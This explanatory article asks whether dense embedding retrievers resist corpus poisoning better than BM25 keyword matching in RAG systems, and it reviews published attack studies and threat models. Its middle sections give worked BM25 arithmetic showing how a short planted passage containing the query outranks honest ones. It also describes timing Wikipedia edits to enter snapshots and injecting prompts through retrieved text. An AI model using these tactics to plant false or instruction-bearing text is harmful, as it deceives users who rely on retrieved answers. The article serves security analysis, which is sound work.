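# Keyword Matching and Contextual Embeddings in Retrieval: Does Matching Meaning Resist Poisoning?

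## Retrieval systems and what it means to poison them

A retrieval system takes a query, searches a large collection of documents, called the corpus, and returns the few that fit the query best. Web search engines, library catalogues and company intranet search boxes work this way. The retriever is the component that scores each document, or each passage cut from a document, against the query. Retrievers come in two broad families. Keyword matching scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, usually with a formula called BM25. Dense retrievers use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space, and rank passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's.

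For a long time, people read the results of retrieval systems themselves. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the results to a language model instead. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and added the highest-ranked chunks to the question before the model wrote its answer. This method, now called RAG, lets an operator update what the system knows by replacing the corpus, without retraining the model. It also makes the corpus worth attacking, because anyone who changes the corpus can change the answers.

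### One question, from corpus to answer

Suppose a user asks who the chief executive of OpenAI is, an example from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a study of false text planted in RAG systems. Most of the work happens before the user types anything. The operator first cuts the documents into chunks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that large chunks bury the main point and small ones break up the meaning, so the chunk size is a compromise. A dense system then computes and stores an embedding for every chunk, while a keyword system stores an index of which words occur where.

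When the question arrives, the retriever gives every passage *p* a score *s(q, p)* against the query *q* and returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. Some systems add a second model, a reranker, which scores these passages more carefully and reorders them. The software then pastes the selected passages and the question into a single prompt, and the language model writes a reply. Keyword and dense systems differ in how they compute *s*, but the rest of the pipeline can be identical.

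In the main experiments of Zou and colleagues, the corpus held 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia and *k* was 5, so the language model saw only five passages for each question. If one of the five contains the claim that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI, the model has to weigh it against the other four passages and what it learned in training. The ranking helps little, because a score measures how well a passage fits the question, not whether the passage is true.

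### Corpus poisoning and its neighbours

Corpus poisoning means adding passages to the corpus so that chosen queries return them. The term goes back to *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023). In its formal definition, an attacker writes a set of passages *A*, far smaller than the corpus *C*, and adds it to *C*. The attack works on a query if at least one passage from *A* is in the top *k* results. The retriever's weights and scoring rule do not change.

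A planted passage *a* is therefore retrieved only if *s(q, a)* beats the score of the *k*-th best passage already competing for the query. That threshold depends on the corpus. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, raised it by adding passages that contained the correct answers and lay close to the target questions. One attack produced the attacker's answer for 62% of questions on the original corpus, 11% after a medium-sized addition of correct passages, and 3% after a large one. Attacks in experiments are thus more likely to succeed on a question that only one or two honest passages address than on a well-covered one, apart from any effect of the choice of retriever.

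Training-time poisoning is one of several problems that resemble corpus poisoning but call for different remedies. It corrupts the data from which the embedding model learns, so cleaning the corpus does not remove the fault from the model. Zhang and colleagues consider attacks that alter the retriever often unrealistic, at least when the operator gets the model from a closed or trusted supplier. Corpus poisoning does not require the attacker to alter the retriever.

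Indirect prompt injection is closer to corpus poisoning. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described attackers who place instructions in data that a language model is likely to retrieve, expecting the model to follow them as if they came from the user. The injected passage supplies an instruction rather than a false fact, but it is harmless unless a query retrieves it. According to *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a later study of such injections, earlier evaluations often skipped this step and showed only what happens once the model has the text in front of it. The same study cites a real case, EchoLeak, in which a poisoned email was used to extract sensitive data without any direct contact with the user. The two categories overlap because getting the text retrieved is a matter of corpus poisoning, and an instruction is one of several things the text might contain.

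Every large corpus also contains ordinary errors, such as outdated figures, rumours and plain mistakes, and a retriever will return them if they fit the query. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a benchmark that consists of misinformation found on the web rather than text that researchers wrote for the purpose. Whether an error is accidental or planted may not matter to the reader of the answer, but it matters a good deal for measurement, because an attacker can revise a passage until it scores well, whereas nobody wrote the accidental error with a ranking in mind.

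### Why planting is feasible

Many corpora draw on sources that strangers can write to. Zhong and colleagues call their attack setting realistic for Wikipedia and Reddit, and Zou and colleagues add fake news, malicious websites and insiders with write access to a company's private collection. EchoLeak suggests that mailboxes can be poisoned too.

A false edit to Wikipedia can end up in a dataset even though volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. People who build datasets usually download periodic snapshots instead of reading the live site, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore time an edit so that the snapshot captures it before a moderator removes it from the live page, and the edit then stays in that snapshot permanently.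 Without making any malicious edits, the researchers used 18 months of edit records to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would probably keep an attacker below the 6.5% figure, though repeated attempts on chosen articles would work in the attacker's favor. They were writing about training data, and knew of no real attack on a dataset of that scale at the time. But a retrieval corpus built from the same snapshot, as in the original RAG work, has the same weakness. Corpus poisoning also requires control of far less than 6.5% of the corpus, as the budgets below show.

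### What the attacker knows and how much the attacker may add

Almost every number in this field depends on assumptions about the attacker, including two about what the attacker knows. The first is how much the attacker knows about the queries. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) distinguishes three levels. At the first level, the attacker knows the exact query. At the second, the attacker knows the topic, such as Harry Potter, and has a sample of questions about it, but not the ones users will ask. At the third, the attacker knows almost nothing and must prepare for queries on any subject using only a broad sample. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran one attack at all three levels, against nine dense retrievers and a corpus of 8.8 million web passages.

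| What the attacker knows about the queries | Planted passages | Queries with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | 100% on all nine retrievers |
| The topic, with sample queries | 10 | Over 50% on average for six of the nine |
| Almost nothing beyond a broad sample | 100 | 5% to 20% for most retrievers |

The corpus and retrievers are the same in every row, but a hundred passages at the bottom of the table achieve much less than a single passage at the top. These results mostly reflect the choice of threat model, so neither the first row nor the last is a general measure of how vulnerable dense retrieval is.

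Ben-Tov and Sharif think the middle level is closest to real search-engine manipulation, where people phrase the same question in many ways. Few defence papers address this level. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers target future queries the attacker cannot list in advance (or, in attacks that steal data, records the attacker has not yet seen), while 2 of 56 defence papers protect against this. The levels are also hard to separate in practice. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that Zhong's group assumed the attacker had a complete set of training queries, then hoped the passages would work on unseen ones. That is a large sample for an attacker who supposedly does not know what users will ask.

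The other kind of knowledge concerns the retriever. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the retriever's weights, the learned numbers that determine every embedding, and can therefore calculate how changing a passage's wording will move its embedding. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot read the weights. Zou and colleagues use a strict definition of black-box, in which the attacker cannot send the retriever even a test query. Other researchers use the term for attackers who lack the weights but can observe how the system responds, which is a considerable advantage. All the results in the table above come from white-box attacks.

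White-box access is plausible because many operators use embedding models that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a RAG application from the chip maker NVIDIA, whose default retriever is public. Ben-Tov and Sharif found open models in seven of the top ten places on a public ranking of retrievers. They also defend white-box tests as a way of finding the worst case, since a retriever that withstands an attacker with the weights should withstand one without them. White-box access makes little difference for keyword matching, because the formula is public and has no learned weights. An outsider mainly lacks the word counts of the particular corpus. Reading the corpus requires a separate kind of access, which the attackers in both studies do not have.

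The last assumption is the budget, the number of passages the attacker may add. Researchers often express it as a share of the corpus, which makes attacks look tiny. Zou and colleagues planted five passages, about 0.0002% of their corpus, for each target question. Their retriever also returned five passages, so the planted ones could be the only text the language model received. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the top results. A budget can also cover all questions together instead of each one separately. Zhong and colleagues set theirs this way, with up to 500 passages for a whole distribution of queries.

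### Two success rates with one name

To succeed, a planted passage in a RAG system must meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition (the passage must reach the top results) and the generation condition (the language model, having read it, must give the attacker's answer). If a planted passage appears among the top results for 80 of 100 queries, and the language model repeats the false claim for 50 of those 80, the retrieval success rate is 80% and the answer success rate is 50%. Dividing 50 by 80 gives a third figure, 62.5%, which measures how persuasive the passages are once retrieved.

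The literature uses "attack success rate" for both of the first two. Zhong and colleagues use it for retrieval, as does *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), while Zou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use it for answers. The same attack can succeed by one definition and fail by the other. As a comparison, Zou's group planted passages that contained only the target question. On the corpus of 2.7 million passages, these took all five places in the results, but the language model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time, which is unsurprising, since a question asserts nothing. False statements without the question took about half the places, yet the model gave the attacker's answer for 69% of questions.

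Answer success also depends on parts of the system other than retrieval. In the original paper, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG reached 97% on this corpus, with Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers and an attack counted as successful if the answer contained the target phrase. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack on the same corpus, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and recorded 62%. Planted passages filled 96% of the available places in both studies, so the 35-point difference must have come from how the answers were generated or scored.

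Retrieval figures are cleaner, but they are not always comparable. Zhong and colleagues looked for a planted passage in the top twenty results, while Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly looked in the top ten, and a planted passage is more likely to appear in a longer list. Xu and colleagues conclude that headline success rates from different papers are "not directly rankable" because the targets, budgets and assumptions differ. Comparisons within one study that hold these fixed and change only the retriever are much stronger evidence.

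The claim that matching meaning resists poisoning is primarily about retrieval. It holds if a retriever that compares meaning returns fewer planted passages than one that compares words, when both search the same corpus with the same queries and the attacker has the same knowledge of those queries and can add the same number of passages.

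## How keyword matching scores a document

Keyword matching is easier to examine than contextual embeddings, because anyone with the word counts can calculate by hand what a planted passage would score under BM25.

### The inverted index

A keyword system builds an inverted index in advance, which lists the documents that contain each word. In an example from the lecture slides for *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, "Brutus" occurs in documents 1, 2, 4, 11, 31, 45, 173 and 174, "Caesar" in 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 16, 57 and 132, and "Calpurnia" in 2, 31, 54 and 101. Together the three lists contain fifteen different documents, and only document 2 is on all of them. For a query with all three names, the retriever scores only those fifteen. A planted passage that shares no indexed word with a query therefore cannot appear in its results.

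The index usually holds word stems rather than whole words. Robertson and Walker (1994) indexed about 743,000 documents this way in *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval*, one of the papers that led to BM25. They also merged British and American spellings and left out about 250 very common words.

### Why rare words count for more

The simplest way to rank the fifteen documents is to count how many query words each contains. In *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, Spärck Jones (1972) showed that this gives matches on common words, which hardly narrow the search, as much weight as matches on rarer ones. In one of her test collections, the stem "flow" occurred in 144 of 200 documents on aerodynamics. But deleting the frequent words made retrieval worse, because people use them in their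 queries and many relevant documents match on little else. In another collection, deletion cut the highest achievable recall (the share of relevant documents the search finds) from 75% to 25%.

Her solution was to keep every word and give the rare ones more weight. In the aerodynamics collection, a document that matched two words found in 15 and 43 documents scored 8, while one that matched two words found in 3 and 7 documents scored 13. The weights improved results on all three of her collections by as much as any other method then available, including carefully built thesauri.

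This weight is now called inverse document frequency, or IDF. If the corpus holds *N* documents and *n* of them contain the word *t*, then

idf(*t*) = log(*N* / *n*)

Robertson's *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* (2004) derives nearly the same quantity from the odds that a document is relevant. Suppose a word occurs in a share *p* of the relevant documents and a share *r* of the others. If words occur independently within each group, finding the word should add log[*p*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *p*))] to a document's score. Before anyone has judged any documents, there is no evidence about *p*, so it can be set to one half, which reduces the weight to log[(1 − *r*) / *r*]. Almost every document is irrelevant to a given query, so *r* is close to *n*/*N*, and the weight becomes log[(*N* − *n*) / *n*]. For rare words, the two versions barely differ. For a word found in more than half the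 corpus, the derived version is negative, so a document would lose points for containing a word from the query. Using *N* instead of *N* − *n* in the numerator avoids this.

IDF depends on how often people use a word, not on what it means. Spärck Jones noted that a word with a precise meaning can still be useless for searching if every document in the collection contains it.

### Repetition and length

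A document that mentions a word ten times is probably more about it than one that mentions it once. The number of times a word occurs in a document is its term frequency, *tf*. TF-IDF formulas multiply some version of this count by the word's IDF weight. In the simplest version, ten occurrences add ten times as much to the document's score as one.

Robertson and Walker objected to this on statistical grounds. In their model, a document either is or is not about the concept that a word stands for. The word occurs at random, but at a higher average rate in documents that are about the concept. The count is therefore only evidence about a yes-or-no fact. After the first few occurrences, a reader can be nearly sure of the answer, and further ones add almost nothing. The model's exact formula has too many unknown quantities to be usable, so Robertson and Walker replaced it with a simple curve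 of the same general shape, *tf* / (*k*₁ + *tf*), which rises quickly and then flattens towards a limit of 1. The constant *k*₁ sets how quickly the curve flattens.

The argument for the flattening depends on honest authors, whose word counts are a by-product of what they chose to write about. When someone picks words in order to be retrieved, the count is no longer evidence of the topic. So although the flattening looks like a defence against spam, the argument for it does not apply there.

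Scores also need correcting for document length, because a long document contains more words of every kind. The City University team behind BM25 discovered partly by accident how much this matters. Their entry for TREC-1, the first in a series of US-sponsored retrieval competitions, used software that truncated documents longer than 64 kilobytes. When they later reran it on the full texts, average precision, a measure of how high the relevant documents rank, fell from 0.12 to 0.10. The simple weights had favoured very long documents, few of which were relevant.

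If a document is long because it is wordy, its term counts should be scaled down in proportion to its length, but if it is long because it covers more ground, they should not be scaled down at all. Real collections contain both kinds of document, so the formula applies a partial correction, and a second constant, *b*, sets its strength.

### The BM25 formula

Robertson, Walker and colleagues, in *Okapi at TREC-3*, their report on the 1994 competition, combined two earlier functions, BM11 and BM15, into BM25. "BM" stands for "best match", and Okapi was the search system in which they implemented it. In the form that most people now use, the score of a passage *p* for a query *q* is

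*s*(*q*, *p*) = Σ idf(*t*) × (*k*₁ + 1) × *tf* / (*K* + *tf*)

*K* = *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *dl* / *avdl*)

The sum runs over the words *t* that occur in both the query and the passage, and *tf* is the number of times *t* occurs in the passage. The passage's length is *dl*, and *avdl* is the average passage length in the corpus. The parameter *b* sets how much the formula corrects for length, from no correction at 0 to full correction at 1. The factor (*k*₁ + 1) is the same for every word, so it does not affect the ranking. It scales the score so that a word occurring once in a passage of average length contributes exactly its IDF weight.

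The theory does not determine the values of *k*₁ and *b*. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, report that values of *k*₁ between 1.2 and 2 and of *b* between 0.5 and 0.8 worked well in experiments, though the best choice varies with the documents and queries.

With *k*₁ = 1.2, *b* = 0.75 and a passage of average length, *K* is 1.2. One occurrence of a query word then multiplies its IDF weight by 2.2 / 2.2, or 1. Two occurrences multiply it by 1.375 and ten by 1.96. The factor never exceeds 2.2, however often the word occurs.

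Suppose the corpus holds 1,000,000 passages. Using natural logarithms, a common word found in 100,000 of them has an IDF weight of 2.30, and a rare word found in 100 has a weight of 9.21. The table shows how much repeating the common word adds to a passage's score under BM25 and under two versions of TF-IDF with no upper limit on this gain.

| Occurrences of the common word | TF-IDF with the plain count | TF-IDF with 1 + log of the count | BM25 |
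|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 3.90 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 23.03 | 7.60 | 4.52 |
| 100 | 230.26 | 12.91 | 5.01 |
| No limit | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.07 |

Under plain TF-IDF, five occurrences of the common word outscore one occurrence of the rare word. Under the logarithmic version, it takes 21 occurrences. Under BM25, no number of occurrences is enough, because the common word's score stays below 5.07 and one occurrence of the rare word scores 9.21.

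### What this means for a planted passage

An attacker can therefore exploit BM25 very effectively by including every word of the query in a short passage, whereas repeating one word works poorly.

Suppose the average passage has 100 words, as in the Wikipedia chunks of the original RAG work, and a user asks a ten-word question in which only two words have significant weight, the common one and the rare one from the example. A genuine 100-word passage that contains each of them once scores 2.30 + 9.21 = 11.51. A planted passage that contains only the question is a tenth of the average length, which lowers *K* to 0.39 and raises the factor for a single occurrence to 1.58, so it scores 18.22. The genuine passage would have to contain each word more than three times to match that score.

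The attacker also has to add a false claim. If this adds thirty words that do not match the query, the score drops to 15.26. That is still higher than the score of an honest passage that uses each query word once, but lower than the 15.83 for one that uses each twice. If the attacker includes the question a second time, the score rises to 18.42. Some repetition therefore helps the attacker when it covers the whole query and the passage is short.

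The attacker does not need the corpus's word counts, because including all the query words is the right tactic whatever their weights. The counts only help predict whether the passage will outrank its competitors. Knowing the wording of the query matters far more. An attacker who knows only the topic could try to cover many possible questions with one long list of words, but in a 300-word passage each matched word adds only 0.55 times its weight to the score, and the two words together add 6.33. Several short passages, each written for one likely wording, would do better, but the attacker would have to insert more passages.

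The planted text also doesn't have to make sense. BM25 ignores word order, so a passage scores the same with its words shuffled, and a sentence that denies a claim can score as well as one that affirms it. Robertson and Zaragoza report that attempts to add word positions to the formula improved accuracy only slightly. They suspect that people could judge many documents relevant or irrelevant even with the words scrambled. That may well be true of ordinary documents, but it offers little reassurance about documents written to deceive a retriever.

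### Keyword stuffing on the web

In the 1990s, web search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, so site owners filled their pages with popular search terms, sometimes in hidden fields or in text the same colour as the background. This practice is called keyword stuffing. A scoring curve that levels off removes much of the benefit of repeating a word many times, which is the crudest form of stuffing, but a page written to contain exactly the words people search for can still score well.

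Search engines responded by adding evidence that a page's author could not simply type. Google's PageRank scored a page by the links pointing to it, giving more weight to links from pages that were themselves well linked. Search engines also used anchor text, the clickable words of a link, which other sites usually write. Robertson and Zaragoza describe a BM25 variant, tuned for one web-search task in 2003, that counted a word in anchor text 35 times as much as a word in the body of the page. They add that a BM25 score plus the logarithm of PageRank can work well for web search. Search engines also trained classifiers to recognise spam pages. Spammers in turn built networks of sites that linked to one another, so links could be manipulated too.

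BM25 alone never secured web search, so the long use of keyword matching on the web is not evidence that it could protect a RAG corpus. A folder of company documents or a set of Wikipedia chunks often lacks the link scores and spam filters that web search engines also use.

### Different words, and the same word twice

If a user asks about a "car" and the best passage says "automobile" throughout, BM25 adds nothing to the passage's score for that word. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, name this vocabulary mismatch problem as the main weakness of exact matching. Failures like this, more than attacks, pushed researchers towards embeddings. Vocabulary mismatch also helps an attacker who knows how users phrase their questions, because legitimate passages that use a different word score poorly and leave a planted passage with less competition.

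An older remedy is to add words to the query. In blind feedback, the system runs a first search, assumes that the top documents are relevant, takes distinctive words from them and searches again with those words added. When Robertson and colleagues used this method on a query about international terrorism and its economic effects, the added words included "bomb", "Libya" and "counterterrorism". Across fifty queries, the method raised average precision from 0.302 to 0.333, but it tends to fail on queries whose first results are poor.

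It also lets a planted document do harm in a second way, by supplying words for the next search if it reaches the first results. Robertson and colleagues added a word only if at least five of the top documents contained it, so one planted document could not have introduced a new word, but five could have.

Keyword matching can also fail in the opposite way, by matching the right word in the wrong sense. A search for "jaguar" returns both cats and cars, since the index has one entry for that string of letters. The statistical model behind BM25 doesn't separate the two senses, because it treats each word as a single topic. Stemming can also confuse different words. The Okapi index stored "international" under the stem "intern", which is also the standard stem of "internal". Other words in the query usually help, because a passage about cats is unlikely to mention engines. Some systems also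 index fixed phrases such as "White House" as single terms, but someone has to decide which phrases qualify.

BM25 remains useful despite these faults. Li and colleagues note that early dense retrievers built on BERT often did worse than BM25 on kinds of data that were not in their training set. Exact matching needs no training, so a rare name or part number works as a search term as soon as it enters the index.

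### Learned sparse models

Some retrievers, of which SPLADE is the best known, keep the inverted index but let a language model set the weights. SPLADE passes a text through a BERT-type model and assigns a weight to every entry in the model's vocabulary, with most weights being zero. The weights depend on context, and words that don't appear in the text can get positive weights, so a passage about automobiles may get some weight under "car". To score a passage, SPLADE multiplies each entry's weight in the query by its weight in the passage and adds up the products. A hybrid system instead computes a keyword score and an embedding score separately and then combines them. According to Li and colleagues, SPLADE only partly reduces vocabulary mismatch. An attacker can't work out a SPLADE score by counting words, because a neural network sets the weights. But SPLADE models are public, so anyone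 who downloads the one in use can run a draft passage through it and read the weights.

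## How BERT and GPT-style models turn text into embeddings

A dense retriever uses the same kind of language model as SPLADE, but its embeddings have several hundred or several thousand entries, none of which stands for a particular word.

### One vector for each word

The method grew out of earlier work on single words. Google researchers published word2vec in 2013, and a Stanford group followed with GloVe in 2014. Both programs give each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of typically 100 to 300 numbers. Word2vec adjusts these numbers until it can predict words from their neighbours, while GloVe fits them to counts of how often words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors for "car" and "automobile" are close even if no passage contains both words.

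These vectors are static, so a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. "Bank" has a single vector that mixes its river and financial senses in proportions that depend on the training text. Keyword matching also fails to distinguish the senses of a word like "jaguar". Averaging the word vectors in a passage gives a crude embedding of the passage, but the average does not depend on word order.

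### How context changes a vector

BERT and GPT are both transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer also starts with one fixed vector per token, which is a word or a piece of a rarer word. It then uses an operation called self-attention to revise each vector based on the others.

Each layer of the network uses three learned matrices to compute three new vectors from every token's current one: a query, a key and a value. (This "query" has nothing to do with the user's search.) To decide how much token *i* should draw on token *j*, the layer takes the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. It divides by the square root of *d*, the length of these vectors, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The token's new vector is the weighted sum of the values:

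weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

new vector(*i*) = Σⱼ weight(*i*, *j*) × *v*ⱼ

Suppose vectors have only two entries, the first for water and the second for money. (The entries of real vectors have no such labels.) Let "river" be (2, 0), "loan" (0, 2) and "bank" (1, 1), and let the three matrices leave vectors unchanged. In "river bank", the dot product of "bank" with itself is 1 + 1 = 2, and with "river" it is 2 + 0 = 2. The scores are equal, so each word gets a weight of one half, and the new vector for "bank" is halfway between (1, 1) and (2, 0), which is (1.5, 0.5). In "bank loan", the same calculation gives (0.5, 1.5). "Bank" starts with the same vector in both phrases, but its new vector has a larger water entry in "river bank" and a larger money entry in "bank loan".

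A real layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, adds the result to the token's old vector and passes the sum through a small network. The next layer repeats these steps on the revised vectors. A weighted sum does not depend on word order, so transformers also take each token's position as input. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" can therefore get different embeddings, whereas BM25 always gives them the same score.

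### BERT and GPT

Google released BERT in 2018. In training, BERT receives text with about 15% of the tokens hidden and has to predict them. Clues to a hidden token can come before or after it, so every token in BERT can draw on every other token.

OpenAI's GPT models, the first of which also appeared in 2018, learn to predict the next token instead. A causal mask sets the weight on all later tokens to zero so that the network cannot copy the answer from further along in the text. In the toy example, the mask makes no difference to "bank" in "river bank", because "river" comes first. In "bank loan", however, "bank" can draw only on itself and stays at (1, 1). Because "loan" can still draw on "bank", the combined information collects in the later tokens.

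Early dense retrievers mostly used BERT. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity open-sources embedding models that match Google and Alibaba*, most leading embedding models now come from language models that process text from left to right. This seems like a handicap for embeddings, but these models are far larger than BERT and have trained on far more text. Developers can also remove the causal mask. The search company Perplexity did so with Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba, then trained the modified model on about 250 billion tokens to fill in gaps as BERT does. By its own measurements, the change improved retrieval by roughly one percentage point.

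*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua et al., 2026) describes a small open model from Google that also began as a left-to-right language model. Google switched it to two-way attention without a separate training stage to adapt it, citing earlier evidence that such a stage is unnecessary. Alibaba's embedding models, described in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), keep the causal mask and still rank near the top. The direction of attention seems to matter less in large models than the toy example suggests.

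### From many vectors to one

The last layer produces one vector per token, but a dense retriever needs one per text. Pooling reduces the token vectors to a single vector, and there are three common ways to do it.

BERT places a special marker in front of every text. First-token pooling takes only the final vector at that marker, which can work because the marker draws on the whole text. Average pooling, or mean pooling, averages the final vectors of all the tokens. Last-token pooling uses the final vector of the last token. It suits models with a causal mask, where only the last token can draw on everything else. Qwen3-Embedding adds an end marker to each text so that the vector always comes from the same symbol.

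Developers choose the pooling method when they train the model, and users have to use the same one. For a comparison on scientific papers, *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) used last-token pooling with Qwen3-Embedding and first-token pooling with SPECTER2, a model made for scientific literature. EmbeddingGemma 2 averages the token vectors, as does Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, which NVIDIA (2026) adapted from a Mistral language model.

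Every method gives a six-word question and a 300-word passage vectors with the same number of entries. A passage about several subjects therefore gets a vector somewhere between the vectors for those subjects. Schechter Vera and colleagues found a related problem with video, which their model also accepts. Doubling the tokens per frame from 280 to 560 lowered the video score from 48.5 to 46.5. They think this is probably because such long inputs dilute both the attention weights and the average.

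### Measuring closeness

Once query and passage have each become a single vector, the retriever compares them with one of two measures. For a query vector **q** and a passage vector **p**, these are

dot product: **q** · **p** = Σ *q*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

cosine similarity: cos(**q**, **p**) = **q** · **p** / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖)

where ‖**q**‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

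Dot product and cosine similarity can rank passages differently. For example, a query at (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 1 with a passage at the same point. With a second passage at (3, 0), it has a dot product of 1.8 but a cosine of 0.6. The dot product ranks the second passage higher because its vector is three times as long, even though it points in a different direction. If a retriever uses the plain dot product, a planted passage can therefore score higher by having a long vector, as well as by pointing in nearly the same direction as the query.

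Many current models, including EmbeddingGemma 2 and Nemotron-3-Embed, scale every embedding to length 1, which makes cosine similarity and dot product identical. NVIDIA's documentation gives cosine similarities between four questions and the four passages that answer them. Two of the questions are about programming, one is about eczema and one is about pollen allergy. Each question scored between 0.66 and 0.80 with its own passage, and no other pairing scored above 0.12. The eczema question and the pollen passage, both about allergic complaints, scored 0.11. These examples are easy, though, because no two passages could plausibly answer the same question.

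Comparing a query with every stored vector is slow in a large corpus. Li and colleagues note that large deployments often use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most of the comparisons but may miss a few good matches. The vectors also take up a lot of storage. Nemotron-3-Embed produces 4,096 numbers per passage, which take up 16 kilobytes at four bytes each. The 21 million Wikipedia chunks in the original RAG work would therefore need about 344 gigabytes.

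To save space, developers train many models so that the first part of each vector can also be used on its own. On a benchmark of code search and related tasks, EmbeddingGemma 2 scored 78.7 with all 768 entries, 76.2 with the first 256 and 71.4 with the first 128.

### Why BERT needed further training

Filling in missing words doesn't require a model to place a question near its answer, and BERT's vectors worked badly for search when people first used them unchanged. In 2019, Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych reported that averaged BERT vectors were worse than averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore context, at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings. Using only the first token's BERT vector was worse still. One likely reason is that the vectors such models produce tend to bunch together in a narrow cone, a finding Li and colleagues credit to Ethayarajh. If all the vectors point in roughly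 the same direction, even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity.

Reimers and Gurevych's solution, Sentence-BERT, trained BERT further on pairs of sentences so that their pooled vectors would reflect how the sentences were related. This also cut the time needed to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours, when BERT had to process every pair together, to about five seconds, when each sentence had its own vector.

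Facebook researchers applied the idea to search in 2020 with Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), the retriever in the original RAG system. They trained one copy of BERT for questions and another for passages, using questions already paired with passages that answered them. On four of five test sets, the share of questions with an answer in the top twenty passages was 9 to 19 percentage points higher for DPR than for BM25. BM25 did better on the fifth, SQuAD, where people wrote the questions while looking at the passages and reused many of the same words.

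### Contrastive training

DPR's training method, with refinements, is still the usual one. The developer takes a query, one passage labelled as right and a number of others treated as wrong. The model embeds them all, and the training adjusts its weights to raise the right passage's similarity relative to the rest. For similarities *s*⁺ (right) and *s*₁, *s*₂, … (wrong), the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

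*L* = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ)) ]

The expression in square brackets is a probability, the share of the total that goes to the right passage. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar scores. Suppose the right passage has a similarity of 0.8 with the query, two wrong ones have similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, and τ is 0.1.

| Passage | Similarity | Divided by 0.1 | Exponential | Probability |
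|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 8 | 2,981.0 | 0.876 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 6 | 403.4 | 0.118 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.006 |

The loss is −log 0.876, or 0.133. If τ were 1, the same similarities would give the right passage a probability of only 0.41. Training pushes each wrong passage away in proportion to its probability, so the one at 0.6 is pushed about twenty times as hard as the one at 0.3. Most of the learning therefore comes from wrong passages that score almost as high as the right one.

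This makes the choice of wrong passages important. The easiest source is the batch, the group of examples that the model processes at once, because the right passage for one query can serve as a wrong passage for the others. Most of these are far off the subject, so developers add hard negatives, passages that look relevant but aren't labelled as answers. EmbeddingGemma 2's loss also compares queries with other queries and passages with other passages, to stop the two kinds of text from gathering in separate regions. A second term spreads the embeddings out, which counteracts the narrow cone.

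If a batch contains a second good answer that nobody labelled, training treats it as a wrong passage and pushes it away from the query. Schechter Vera and colleagues screen out exact duplicates within a batch, which catches only the most obvious cases.

Small models often learn partly by reproducing a larger model's embeddings. EmbeddingGemma 2 spent most of its training copying the embeddings of a larger Google model, then switched to the contrastive loss. In a test on images, video and documents, an early version scored 52.3 after the copying stage. More copying left the score unchanged, while contrastive training raised it to 55.5.

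This training rewards the model for ranking the labelled passage above the other passages it is compared with. The loss does not measure whether a passage is true. If someone copied the right passage for a question about OpenAI's chief executive and changed the name, the loss would not push the copy away from the question unless a developer had included such copies as wrong passages.

Some training data may move the embeddings of false statements closer to those of true ones. NVIDIA's list of datasets for Nemotron-3-Embed includes HoVer, a collection of claims, some of them false, to be checked against Wikipedia. When developers train a retriever on data like this, the right passage for a false claim is normally the one that refutes it, so training moves the embeddings of the two closer together. This helps search engine users, because someone who looks up a false rumour needs to find the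 correction, but it also means that two texts can have similar embeddings and still disagree.

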